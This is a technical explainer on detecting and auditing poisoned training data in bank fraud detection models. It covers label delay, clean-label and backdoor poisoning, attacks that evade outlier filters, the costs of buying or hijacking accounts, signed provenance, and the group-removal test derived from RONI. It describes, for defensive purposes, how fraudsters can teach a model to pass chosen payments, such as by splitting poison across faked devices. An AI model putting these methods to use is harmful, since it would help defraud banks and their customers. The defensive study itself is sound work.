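# Detecting and auditing poisoned training data in fraud detection models

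## How fraud models learn and how their training data is poisoned

A fraud detection model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Banks, card issuers and payment processors use these models because their staff can check only a small share of payments. A training algorithm builds the model from past payments, each labeled "fraud" or "legitimate". Customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change, so the operator regularly retrains the model on newer payments.

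Some of those newer payments come from fraudsters, who can use them to poison the training data. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model trained on them makes errors the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without breaking into the bank's systems. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, points out that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels. A card payment is one such channel, and it can influence the model if the bank later trains on it.

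### From card payment to training example

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one that a payment company uses every day. Suppose a customer of such a company spends €60 in an online shop.

The request first goes through conventional security checks, such as those on the card's status, balance and spending limit. Blocking rules written by investigators then refuse any payment that is plainly fraudulent. These rules use only the raw fields of the request, such as the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. If the payment passes, the system authorises it.

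The raw fields are hard to interpret on their own, since €60 may be routine on one card and odd on another. After authorisation, the system adds features computed from the account's history, such as the customer's average weekly spending, the number of payments that day or the location of the last purchases. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) used 13 such features, including the sum of all payments made in the same country during the previous 24 hours. An attacker can also manipulate these features, because every payment on an account changes the features of later payments. A week of small purchases raises the account's usual number of payments per day, so a later burst of purchases stands out less.

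The model turns all the features into a score, its estimate of the probability of fraud. The payments with the highest scores become alerts. An investigator calls the cardholder, asks whether the payment was genuine and records the answer as the label. If the cardholder denies making it, the investigator blocks the card and usually checks its other recent payments too, so one alert can produce several labels.

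Most payments never reach an investigator, and the €60 purchase probably doesn't either. If the customer later finds it on a statement and disputes it, it is labeled fraud once the paperwork is complete. If nobody disputes it within a set period, such as one month, the system labels it legitimate by default. Either way, the payment's features and label enter the training set. The model is usually retrained once a day, and the new model's scores determine which of the next day's payments investigators see.

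Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also formalize this loop. Investigators can check *k* alerts a day, and the alerts of day *t* are the *k* payments with the highest scores. The first source of labels, the feedback set *F<sub>t</sub>*, contains all recent payments from the cards behind those alerts. The second, *D<sub>t−δ</sub>*, contains every payment from day *t−δ*, where *δ* is the number of days the operator waits before treating undisputed payments as legitimate. *D<sub>t−δ</sub>* is older than *F<sub>t</sub>* and makes up the vast majority of the training data. The fixed delay is a simplification, because disputes arrive at very different times.

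### Late labels and wrong labels

Nguyen and colleagues measured how long it takes to confirm fraud in a working system. Investigators had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. The figures cover only cards on which someone eventually noticed fraud, so they leave out undetected fraud, which matters most for poisoning.

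*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and the arrival of its true label. During this period, an operator cannot measure how well the model is doing on current payments. Tittelfitz (2023) notes in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* that waiting for labels to mature before training discards the most recent data, which can be the most valuable when fraud keeps changing.

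The default label causes a second problem. The training set marks undisputed payments as "legitimate", including frauds that both the system and the cardholder missed. Tittelfitz, who works on fraud prevention at Amazon Web Services, considers this error more common than labelling genuine payments as fraud. Customers wrongly accused of fraud can complain and have the label corrected, but missed frauds go unreported.

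The model's own decisions also affect which labels exist. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes the resulting selection bias, which appears when the chance of observing a label depends on the model's decision or on the label itself. A refused payment never produces a dispute, so the operator may never learn whether the refusal was right. Investigators don't call the cardholder about a fraud with a low score. If the cardholder misses it too, it enters the next training set labelled as legitimate, and the next model becomes slightly more likely to miss the same kind of fraud.

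This can happen unintentionally, but fraudsters can also cause it. Tittelfitz mentions people who open accounts and deliberately abandon them. The accounts have the attributes of fraudulent ones but are never used in a way that would justify closing them, so they stay labeled "legitimate" and the model learns that those attributes are harmless. Some attackers can also change labels directly, for instance by filing false disputes.

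### Poisoning, evasion and the kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens afterwards, when the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input to get past it. NIST's examples of evasion include a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences through a face recognition check as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. A card thief who splits a €900 purchase into three smaller ones to keep the fraud score low is also using evasion.

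Evasion and poisoning require different responses. Blocking a card stops further evasion with that card, but poisoned examples stay in the training data and affect each new model until somebody removes them or they become too old to use. A single payment can both evade and poison, since a fraudulent payment that the current model misses and nobody disputes enters the next model's training data mislabeled as legitimate.

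The real poisoning cases that NIST lists involve chatbots, spam filters and malware classification. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through. Others submitted many near-identical variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware family. Both attacks relied on the operator continuing to train on new submissions, as operators of fraud models also do. The evidence for poisoning in payments is experimental and includes tests on bank transfers.

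Attackers differ in what they want from the poisoned model. An *availability* attack, also called indiscriminate poisoning, degrades the model as a whole. The simplest version flips labels, marking frauds as legitimate and legitimate cases as fraud. At a bank, this might cause so many false alarms that investigators stop trusting the alerts.

A *targeted* attack makes the model accept chosen transactions, such as large gift card purchases from one shop, and leaves the rest of its behaviour largely intact. In a related method, the *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants a pattern called the trigger in the training data and later adds it to any input they want the model to accept. NIST notes that a backdoor requires control over both training data and later inputs. Such control is hard to get in many settings, but easy for a fraudster who makes payments before and after retraining.

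*Clean-label* poisoning leaves the labels correct, and an attacker can use it for any of these goals. Suppose the gift card fraudster opens an account, buys gift cards from the shop every week and pays for all of them. Each purchase is legitimate and labeled as legitimate. Together they teach the model that such purchases are safe, and the fraudster then makes the same purchases with stolen cards. Correcting labels doesn't prevent this attack because none of the labels are wrong.

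A fraudster has good reason to prefer poisoning that makes a model miss a few transactions over poisoning that damages it generally. NIST observes that general damage, known as an availability attack, usually shows up in standard performance measures because it makes the results much worse. Missing a few transactions may barely change those measures, especially in fraud detection.

### Measuring a model when fraud is rare

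Fraud data is heavily imbalanced, with far more legitimate payments than frauds. If 100 of 100,000 payments are frauds, a model that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, although it is useless. A model that flags 480 payments, of which 80 are frauds and 400 are legitimate, catches 80% of the frauds but is less accurate, at 99.58%.

| Measure | Meaning | Flags nothing | Flags 480 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
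| Accuracy | Share of all payments classified correctly | 99.9% | 99.58% |
| Recall | Share of actual frauds that the model catches | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged payments that are frauds | Undefined | 16.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate payments wrongly flagged | 0% | 0.4% |

The useful model has the lower accuracy. Its false positive rate looks tiny, but five out of six alerts are false alarms because even a small share of 99,900 legitimate payments is large compared with 100 frauds.

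Now suppose an attacker poisons the training data so that the second model misses five frauds it would otherwise have caught. Accuracy falls from 99.58% to 99.575%, which nobody would notice. Recall falls from 80% to 75%, which is easier to notice, but with only 100 frauds in the sample, a change of that size could also be chance. Recall for the affected kind of payment would drop much further, but the operator would need to know which kind to check.

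All of these measures depend on labels, so wrong labels distort them too. If no cardholder disputes the 20 frauds that the second model missed, the records show 80 frauds, all of them caught, and a measured recall of 100%. Wrong labels can also make the false positive rate look worse than it is. Suppose the operator tests the model on older payments, and 40 of the 80 frauds it flags are labeled "legitimate" because nobody reported them. The operator then counts 440 false positives instead of 400. Tittelfitz found that noisy labels can inflate the measured false positive rate by as much as 190%. An operator who believes the inflated figure will require a higher score to flag a payment, and more fraud will get through.

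### Deleting outliers

A common defence is to clean the training data before using it. The operator scores each example by how unusual it is, deletes the most unusual ones and trains on the rest. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning: poison has to differ strongly from other examples with the same label to pull the model far from what it would otherwise learn, and such examples are easy to find.

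Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this reasoning in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They attacked models trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, and allowed the attacker to add poison equal to 3% of the clean examples. They ran each attack against five filters separately. The first filter measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, and the second measured that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The third measured how badly an initial model fitted the example. The fourth checked whether the example departed from the main directions in which the data varies, and the fifth measured the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Every filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class, which was more data in total than the attacker had added.

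The attacks still worked. On a data set of Enron emails, the spam filter's test error rose from 3% to 24%. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, error rose from 12% to 29%.

The first of two techniques that made this possible was to place poisoned examples close together. A filter that flags isolated examples misses a tight cluster because the poisoned examples are near neighbours of one another. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear model and under certain conditions on the filter, clustering need not weaken the attack. In these cases, copies of two distinct examples, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of poisoned examples could. The attacker can add a little random noise so that the copies are not exact duplicates.

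Clustering poisoned examples does not get them past a filter that measures distance from the class centre, because a small amount of poison hardly moves the centre. To evade such filters, Koh and colleagues searched for the most damaging examples that stayed within the distance limit.

The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects, since the models were linear and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The older attacks tested were not designed to evade filters, and all of them failed against the filters. The 24% figure therefore shouldn't be used as a forecast for a fraud model. The more general finding is that poison can do serious damage without being unusual enough for a filter to detect.

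Later work found that the damage from poisoning depends heavily on the dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best available attacks on undefended linear models, again with 3% poison. Error rose by more than 30 percentage points on the Enron emails, by about 9 on a set of dog and fish images, and by less than 4 on some pairs of handwritten digits. The attacks were not effective on Adult, which is the closest of these datasets to payment data in that it is a table of personal records. According to their analysis, the results differ because a model is harder to poison when its two classes lie far apart with little spread, and when the attacker has little freedom in choosing examples. This is only limited reassurance for a bank, because the attacks aimed to raise average error, and a model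 that resists them may still be vulnerable to an attack that lets a few chosen payments through.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker did not know which defence was in place and balanced damage against the risk of detection, often by altering more examples by smaller amounts. The attacks got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. The researchers also built a new filter that uses the model's uncertainty about its predictions, and it reduced the damage. In malware detection, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports that deleting the 5% most suspicious samples in each class gave only limited protection against poisoned samples that were valid program files and lay close to normal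 ones. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label poison.

Human review does not reliably catch poisoned data either. *SAGE* (2026) reports that 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poison that altered features but left labels unchanged.

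Filters do make poisoning harder. Cinà and colleagues point out that smaller changes are harder to detect but also affect the model less, so a careful attacker needs more poison. In a payment system, this means more purchases and perhaps more accounts. But filtering can also weaken the bank's model, more so than in most fields. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the main sign of fraud is a payment that departs from the customer's habits. A new type of fraud is likely to look unusual even among known frauds, so a filter that deletes the strangest examples may delete the ones the model most needs to learn from. The gift card fraudster's weekly purchases stay in the training set because they are regular and fully paid.

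### Judging examples by their origin

An attacker can make a payment look ordinary by choosing its amount, merchant and time. Choosing which account the bank records it under is much harder, because the attacker must control that account. Poisoned payments from one attacker will therefore tend to collect in the accounts that attacker controls, even if each payment looks normal.

Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails, records of which user supplied or changed which data, so that an operator can find and exclude malicious users after an attack. NIST lists tracking where data came from among the measures against targeted poisoning. The same records can also help to find the poison. The bank can group its training examples by account and test how all of one account's payments together affect the model. In the gift card case, no single purchase reveals the fraudster, but a model trained without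 that account's purchases might catch more of the gift card fraud that follows.

Here, the account is a *grouping feature*, a recorded fact about where a training example came from. Researchers call this a provenance feature. The defender uses it to sort examples into *groups* that share the same value, so all payments on one account form one group.

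## Choosing the feature by which to group training examples

A grouping feature is useful only if attackers can't set it to any value they like. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an attacker who poisons a credit card company's fraud model by misreporting transactions to the company. The attacker can alter a transaction's details and affect whether the company classes it as fraud, but can't change which account the company posts it to. If a cardholder falsely disputes twenty purchases, the training data gains twenty wrong fraud labels, all under that cardholder's account number.

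The attacker is otherwise powerful. They may have seen data similar to the training data, and they can choose any features and labels for their poisoned examples. But they can corrupt only some of the accounts, because each takes time and money. Baracaldo and colleagues assume this limit and do not measure it for card accounts. Their attacker wants to make the whole model unusable, whereas the gift card fraudster wants only certain purchases to pass, but both need accounts to supply poisoned examples.

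*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the features of a transaction made with a stolen card into those the thief controls, such as the amount; those the thief knows but can't change, such as the card number; and those the thief doesn't know, such as the card's earlier transactions. The thief also has a limited set of cards, which the bank may block one by one. The paper studies evasion, but a poisoner who uses stolen cards faces the same limits.

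### What each field costs an attacker

The table compares the fields a bank might use to group its training examples. Forging a value means making the record contain false information, while obtaining many values means spreading payments across different values, all of which may be true.

| Field | Who writes it | Forging a value | Obtaining many values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The payer | No need, since the payer chooses it | Free |
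| Time | The bank's clock | Hard, but the payer chooses when to pay | Free |
| Merchant | The merchant's payment provider | Hard without a dishonest merchant | Cheap, by shopping in more places |
| Device | The customer's phone or browser | Cheap, with software that fakes device details | Cheap |
| IP address | The network that carries the request | Cheap, through a rented connection | Cheap |
| Payee account | The payer | No need, since the payer can send money to anyone | Free for other people's accounts, costly for the attacker's own |
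| Customer account | The customer's bank | Requires access to the bank's systems | Costly, since the attacker must open, buy or steal each one |
| Reporting bank (where several banks pool their data) | The operator of the pool | Requires the bank's credentials | Very costly |
| Person or channel that set the label | The bank's case system | Requires a staff login or access to the system | Hard, since there are few to choose from |

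The merchant field shows why a grouping feature should be hard to vary as well as hard to fake. An attacker can hardly fake a shop's name but has no need to, because buying from ten shops produces ten genuine values.

Criminals can change devices and IP addresses easily and at little cost. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a ready supply of residential proxies, which route criminals' traffic through ordinary home connections. In research published in 2026, Group-IB, a security company that sells fraud detection, examined how criminals open business accounts in France. The criminals used racks of mobile modems with French SIM cards and changed IP address between attempts. Their browsers also showed several device fingerprints (the technical details by which a website recognises a device) within one session, whereas an honest customer's fingerprint rarely changes halfway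 through a form. The phones that the criminals later used to operate the accounts cost $75 to $100 each.

### Four tests for a grouping feature

Baracaldo and colleagues require a secure record of where each example came from, and a feature that indicates how the poison will cluster. Their reasoning also depends on the cost of new sources, and their experiments show that group size matters. A bank can therefore put four tests to each candidate:

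- **The record is authentic.** The attacker can't write or alter the value.
- **New values are costly.** Otherwise the attacker can put every poisoned example in a group of its own.
- **Poison is concentrated in few groups.** The groups that contain poison should contain little else, and most groups should contain none.
- **Groups hold enough data.** The audit compares a model trained with the group to one trained without it, so the group must be large enough to make a visible difference.

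Amount and time are unsuitable because the payer chooses them, and device and IP address are unsuitable because a fraudster can change them cheaply. The recorded merchant is genuine, but grouping by merchant would put the gift card fraudster's purchases in the same group as those of every honest customer of the shop. If the bank deleted that group, the model would lose most of what it had learned about the shop.

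The payee account is a better candidate for grouping bank transfers. Suppose an attacker wants the model to accept transfers to an account they own, and sends that account many harmless payments from several others. Grouping by payee puts all these payments in one group, while grouping by customer account splits them across several. Grouping by payee fails when the payee is an honest business, as in the gift card case.

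The reporting bank's identity is authentic, and an attacker would find it very hard to create more banks. But one fraudster may have accounts at five banks, which would split the fraudster's payments across five groups made up almost entirely of honest customers' payments. Grouping by bank is better suited to problems such as a bank whose staff or software labels payments wrongly. Grouping by the person or channel that set the label can expose a corrupt investigator or an abused dispute form, but not clean-label poison.

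The bank should group training examples by customer account. The bank itself records the account for each example, an attacker has to pay for each new account, and one attacker's poisoned examples are concentrated in the few accounts they hold. Grouping by card number would split a customer's history in two when a card is replaced, because the new card usually has a different number.

Whether accounts hold enough data depends on the bank. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, worked with five years of retail banking records from India. They were looking for money mules, people whose accounts receive criminal money and pass it on. Their data contained 237.8 million transactions, which gives these averages:

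| Grouping feature | Number of groups | Average transactions per group |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | 96,091 | about 2,500 |
| Counterparty (the other party to the payment) | 105,107 | about 2,300 |
| Customer's address | 69,616 | about 3,400 |
| Bank branch | 9,000 | about 26,400 |
| Postal code | 5,720 | about 41,600 |

The table has no row for IP addresses. That field was empty for 66% of transactions and nearly unique for the rest, so Ahmad and Deodhar dropped it. Grouping by it would have produced millions of groups with about one payment each.

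The average of 2,500 transactions per account covers five years, so a bank that trains on one month of payments would have only about 40 per account. Transaction counts also vary widely between accounts. In the history that Ahmad and Deodhar's models could use, the median was 1,987 transactions for ordinary accounts and 1,196 for mule accounts, and another 1,809 ordinary accounts had no transactions. If poisoners' accounts resemble mule accounts, the groups that matter most will be smaller than usual.

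Grouping by postal code or branch gives each group plenty of data but doesn't concentrate the poison enough. A postal code covers 17 accounts on average, so an attacker's account would share its group with about 16 others. Grouping by customer instead of account would change almost nothing in this data, which has 95,820 customers for 96,091 accounts. At a bank where people often hold several accounts, grouping by customer would stop an attacker from dividing poison among accounts in the same name.

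Larger groups also make mistakes more harmful. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that each contributed the same number of examples, with 10% of the devices sending poison. With 10 examples per device, removing suspicious groups raised the model's accuracy from 68.4% to 80.2%. With 50 per device, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. They concluded that choosing the group size carefully is important because wrongly deleting a large honest group does so much damage. The data was artificial and had only two features, so a bank can't take a target group size from these figures.

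One objection applies to groups of any size. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, consider it extremely difficult even for many fraudsters working in parallel to affect a production model, because the system processes so many transactions every day. If they are right, deleting one account's payments won't visibly change the model either, and the audit will find nothing. The objection is strong against attacks on overall accuracy but weaker against the gift card fraudster, whose influence is diluted only by similar purchases from the same shop. If the shop sells few gift cards, one account could supply a large share of the examples from which the model learns about them. An audit that measures only overall performance could easily miss that account's influence.

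### Grouping by two features at once

Baracaldo and colleagues suggest grouping by several features together, so that all examples in a group share the same value for each feature. A bank might group by account and device, which puts payments from a customer's phone in one group and payments from their laptop in another. This could help with a partly controlled account, where an attacker makes some of the transactions in a real customer's account. Grouping by account alone mixes the poisoned transactions with the customer's honest ones, which dilutes the poison, but also grouping by device may separate them.

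Each added feature makes groups smaller and more numerous. If every account in the Indian data were active throughout, grouping by account and calendar month would reduce the average group from about 2,500 transactions to about 40 and raise the number of groups from 96,091 to 5.8 million. Because the basic form of the audit retrains the model for every group, the amount of computation rises by the same factor. Some combinations of features also produce groups too small to test. If a customer has disputed three payments, grouping by account and label channel puts those three in a separate group, and three examples will rarely change a model measurably.

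Adding a second feature that is easy to fake can undo the protection that the first one provides. Suppose the gift card fraudster makes 50 purchases from one account. Grouping by account keeps all 50 together, but grouping by account and device puts each purchase in its own group if the fraudster fakes a new device each time. This spreads the poison over as many groups as using 50 accounts would, without the fraudster having to buy any more accounts.

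The second feature should therefore be one that the bank sets and the attacker can't easily vary. The posting month is reasonably safe, because an attacker has to wait to use more months. Grouping by month also suits an account that a thief took over partway through its history. A bank that wants to group by device can limit the number of retrainings by testing whole accounts first and subdividing only those that look suspicious. However, an account in which honest payments completely hide the poison would still pass the first test.

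### Real accounts with dishonest holders

An authentic account number identifies the account that made a payment, but doesn't show who was operating it or whether they were honest. Baracaldo and colleagues point out that a hacker may take over a Twitter account, but the record of which account sent a tweet is still accurate. The same is true of a stolen bank account. Grouping by account number still works in this case because the thief's payments fall under one number, although the group also includes the real customer's payments.

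New accounts are a greater threat, because they let an attacker create new groups. Group-IB describes how criminals in France get past the identity checks meant to prevent this. They set up a phishing site, such as a fake mortgage advice service, collect a visitor's personal details, and use them to apply for an account in the visitor's name. Then they contact the victim by phone or message and persuade them to complete what sounds like a routine identity check. The bank sees a real person with a real document, on their own device and home connection. Once the account is approved, the criminals take it over through the bank's mobile app.

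The identity in such a record is real, and the person it names may not know that the account exists. Other account holders take part willingly. The Free Press Journal's *Cyber Fraud* reports that police in the Indian city of Indore arrested seven people in September 2026 over a trade in bank accounts, and that some had allegedly supplied their own. André Ferraz, the head of the identity company Incognia, told Biometric Update in 2026 that today's mule accounts have often passed every check at opening. More than half of the respondents to Incognia's survey said that such handovers were harder to detect than many other kinds of fraud, though Incognia has an interest in that finding because it sells products for detecting them.

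Prices show how far the cost of an account protects the bank:

| What the attacker buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Text message verification for an online account, UK | $0.10 |
| Text message verification for an online account, US | $0.26 |
| Text message verification for an online account, Japan | $4.93 |
| Budget account at a European payment app | from $140 |
| Verified freelancer account at a European payment app | $300 to $700 |
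| Savings account, Indore | 15,000 to 20,000 rupees (roughly $200) |
| Current account, Indore | 100,000 to 150,000 rupees |

The first three prices are averages for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Group-IB collected the European prices from criminal marketplaces, and the Indian prices come from the police in Indore. Sellers' asking prices may differ from what buyers pay. The bank accounts usually come with a card and everything else needed to operate them.

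Grouping training examples by user account gives little protection to an online shop that verifies its users only by text message, because an attacker can verify a hundred American accounts for $26. A hundred verified freelancer accounts would cost $30,000 to $70,000, which would deter someone hoping to get a few gift card purchases accepted but not a gang that expects to steal millions.

An account's purchase price can understate or overstate the real cost of using it for poisoning. The poisoner also has to fund the account's payments and keep it open until the bank accepts them as legitimate, perhaps a month after each one. But a gang that already owns accounts for laundering money can use them for poisoning without buying more. Ahmad and Deodhar describe mule accounts in India as cheap to open and disposable once detected.

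The supply of mule accounts also appears to be large. AML Intelligence, citing the fraud prevention body Cifas, reported more than 13,000 UK cases of money muling in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Group-IB estimates that nearly one in seven people who sign up for a business account in France is a mule. It extrapolated this figure from its own customers' data, and sign-ups include accounts that banks soon close. Even so, the estimate casts doubt on the assumption that attackers control only a small share of accounts. That assumption may hold for a bank's customers as a whole but not for those who joined last month.

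A bank could respond by leaving payments from very new accounts out of the training data. Attackers would then have to keep each account open longer, but the model would learn little about new customers, among whom fraud may be especially common. The bank can also look for links between accounts. In the French cases, the sign-up and the later takeover came from the same block of IP addresses, even though the device had changed. An IP address is a poor grouping feature on its own, but it can help show that several accounts belong to one attacker.

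### What signed records prove

Everything so far assumes that nobody has altered the account numbers in the training data. Cryptographic signatures can check this. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), propose a system called VAMP, which protects training data, software and finished models. For training data, it works as follows:

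1. The creator of the data computes a *hash* of the examples and their labels. A hash is a short string that would almost certainly come out different if anyone changed a single character.
2. The creator puts the hash in a small file, the manifest, along with a description of the data, and signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else holds. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the creator's name.
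3. The system enters the manifest, or a hash of it, in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived. A signature alone can't reliably do this, since the signer may have set their own clock wrongly on purpose.
4. Before training, the bank checks the signature, computes the hash again from the data it has received and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

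If an intruder has moved fifty payments from one account to another or changed their labels since the signing, the two hashes differ and the bank knows that something is wrong. Stokes and colleagues contrast this with statistical methods of detecting poison, which produce false alarms and misses. A hash comparison is practically certain, but it can only establish whether the data has changed since a particular party signed it.

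The check can't establish that the data was true when it was recorded. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen et al., 2018) gives an example from pollution control. A regulator places sensors around factories and trains a model on their readings to learn which chemicals harm the air. Each sensor signs its readings with a key derived from physical irregularities in its chip, so no other device can imitate it. A factory manager who wants to keep emitting a harmful chemical waits for a day when the air is expected to be clean, then releases some of the chemical beside the sensor. The sensor measures correctly and signs the result, and the model learns to associate the chemical with clean air.

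A false dispute works the same way. The cardholder denies making a purchase, the bank labels it as fraud in good faith, and every later check confirms that the label is the one the bank signed. Signatures therefore help a grouping feature pass the authenticity test but don't affect its results on the other three.

What a signature proves also depends on what was signed. VAMP can compute one hash for an entire data set or separate hashes for parts of it. If a payment processor signs one file a month for all its customers, the signature proves that the processor issued the file, not that each payment in it belongs to the stated account. The hashes would not reveal whether an employee had changed account numbers before the signing. The bank gets more protection if its payment system signs each record, including the account number, when it is posted, and if any later change to the label gets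 its own signed entry identifying who made it.

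## Testing each group against trusted examples

Once a bank has sorted its training examples by account, it can apply the *group removal test*, in which it trains the model with and without one account's payments. If the model does better without them, the account may contain poison. To compare the two versions, the bank needs a *trusted set* of examples whose features and labels it has verified and believes to be free of poison.

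### Reject on Negative Impact

The group removal test developed from a test for single examples called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed RONI in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* to protect SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labeled emails, against spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the filter trains on such messages, it learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate email. About 100 of these messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most people.

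To test one email, RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool. It trains the filter on the 20 messages, trains it again on the same 20 plus the email being tested, and counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. It repeats this five times with new samples and rejects the email if the average increase in errors is large.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on seven variants of the attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the validation sample, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 additional errors. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack email and flagged none of the ordinary spam.

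The conditions were favourable because each attack email contained a whole dictionary and was added to only 20 other messages. A card payment has a fixed number of features, so one poisoned payment can't do nearly as much damage.

RONI failed against a *focused* attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to contain. RONI could not tell these messages from ordinary spam, because the harm fell on an email that had not yet arrived and the validation messages might not resemble it. Similarly, if the trusted set contains no gift card fraud of the kind the gift card fraudster is planning, even testing whole accounts won't reveal the harm from the fraudster's purchases.

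### The algorithm step by step

Baracaldo and colleagues applied RONI's comparison to groups in their 2017 paper. Their Algorithm 1 takes all the data *D*, the trusted set *D<sub>T</sub>* and a grouping feature, here the account number. It then works as follows:

1. Set the trusted examples aside. The untrusted examples that remain are *D<sub>U</sub>*.
2. Sort *D<sub>U</sub>* into groups *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each account.
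3. For the first group, train one model on all of *D<sub>U</sub>* and another on *D<sub>U</sub>* without that group.
4. Measure how well both models perform on the trusted set.
5. If the model trained without the group does better, flag the group and delete it from *D<sub>U</sub>* immediately.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other group, then return the list of flagged groups.

The method uses the trusted examples only to measure performance, not to train either model. It works with any training algorithm that learns from labeled examples. Because step 5 deletes a flagged group immediately, the method tests later groups against cleaner data, and the results can depend on the order of testing. As written, the method trains two models for each group. But a bank can reuse the model trained on all of *D<sub>U</sub>* until it deletes a group, so it needs little more than one training run per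 group.

This version flags a group for any improvement, however small. IBM's patent application for the method, Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance*, adds a threshold *ε*. If *P*(*X*) is the performance on the trusted set of a model trained on *X*, the gain from removing group *i* is

*ω<sub>i</sub>* = *P*(*D<sub>U</sub>* without *D<sub>i</sub>*) − *P*(*D<sub>U</sub>*)

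and the algorithm flags the group only if *ω<sub>i</sub>* is greater than *ε*. Suppose the trusted set contains 400 frauds. The model catches 312 of them (78%) when it trains on a certain account and 324 (81%) when it doesn't. The gain is 3 percentage points, so a threshold of 1 point would flag the account. This version also reports the gain for each flagged group, which lets investigators start with the most harmful accounts.

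### Why a group shows what one payment hides

With 400 trusted frauds, for example, measured recall can only change in steps of 0.25 percentage points. Removing one payment from among millions will rarely shift the model's scores enough to move even one trusted fraud across the alert threshold, so the measured effect is usually zero.

Fifty poisoned payments that push the model in the same direction shift it about fifty times as far as one. Legitimate payments push it in various directions, so their effects partly cancel out. If those directions were completely random, fifty legitimate payments would shift the model only about seven times as far as one (roughly the square root of fifty). Real customers have habits, so their payments cancel out less than this, but an account with a single purpose should still be easier to detect from its payments as a group than from any one of them.

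Repetition is another reason to test groups. If the gift card fraudster makes fifty nearly identical purchases, removing one leaves forty-nine that have the same effect on the model. Removing all fifty shows what the model would have learned without them. Placing poisoned examples close together can get them past an outlier filter, but it doesn't help an attacker evade a group test if the examples all belong to one account.

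Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues add that testing whole groups makes up for some gaps in the trusted set, because a larger effect shows up even in a sparse sample. But it can't make up for having no trusted examples of the kind of fraud the attacker is targeting.

### Experiments on simulated devices

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the algorithm on their simulated devices, treating each device as a group. They used no fraud data. Each device was either wholly honest or wholly dishonest, so the experiments don't cover accounts that an attacker only partly controls. The models were support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary placed as far from both as possible.

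The first data set was artificial and had two features. The attacker poisoned it by taking honest examples, flipping their labels and moving their features closer to the class under attack. The researchers set the classes close together, which makes poison hardest to detect. The second data set consisted of handwritten 0s and 4s, and the attacker adjusted each poisoned image step by step to do more damage.

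The evaluation compared four models on a separate set of honest examples. The first was trained on all the data, the second on what remained after the group removal test, and the third on what remained after an improved version of RONI. The fourth was trained only on honest examples, to show what perfect detection would achieve.

The researchers first measured how many trusted examples the test needs. On the artificial data, with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the attack lowered the undefended model's accuracy by about 20%. The group removal test began to help at about 120 trusted examples and came close to perfect detection at 280. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2018 with a calibrated threshold, the test began to help at 100 examples and came close to perfect detection at 380. On the handwritten digits, 90 trusted images brought a large improvement, and detection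 was close to perfect with 150.

A bank would need far more trusted examples. The digit models had only 120 training images, so the trusted set was about as large as the training set. Each of the dozen devices supplied about a twelfth of the training data. One account among 100,000 has a much smaller effect on the model, and detecting a smaller effect takes more trusted examples.
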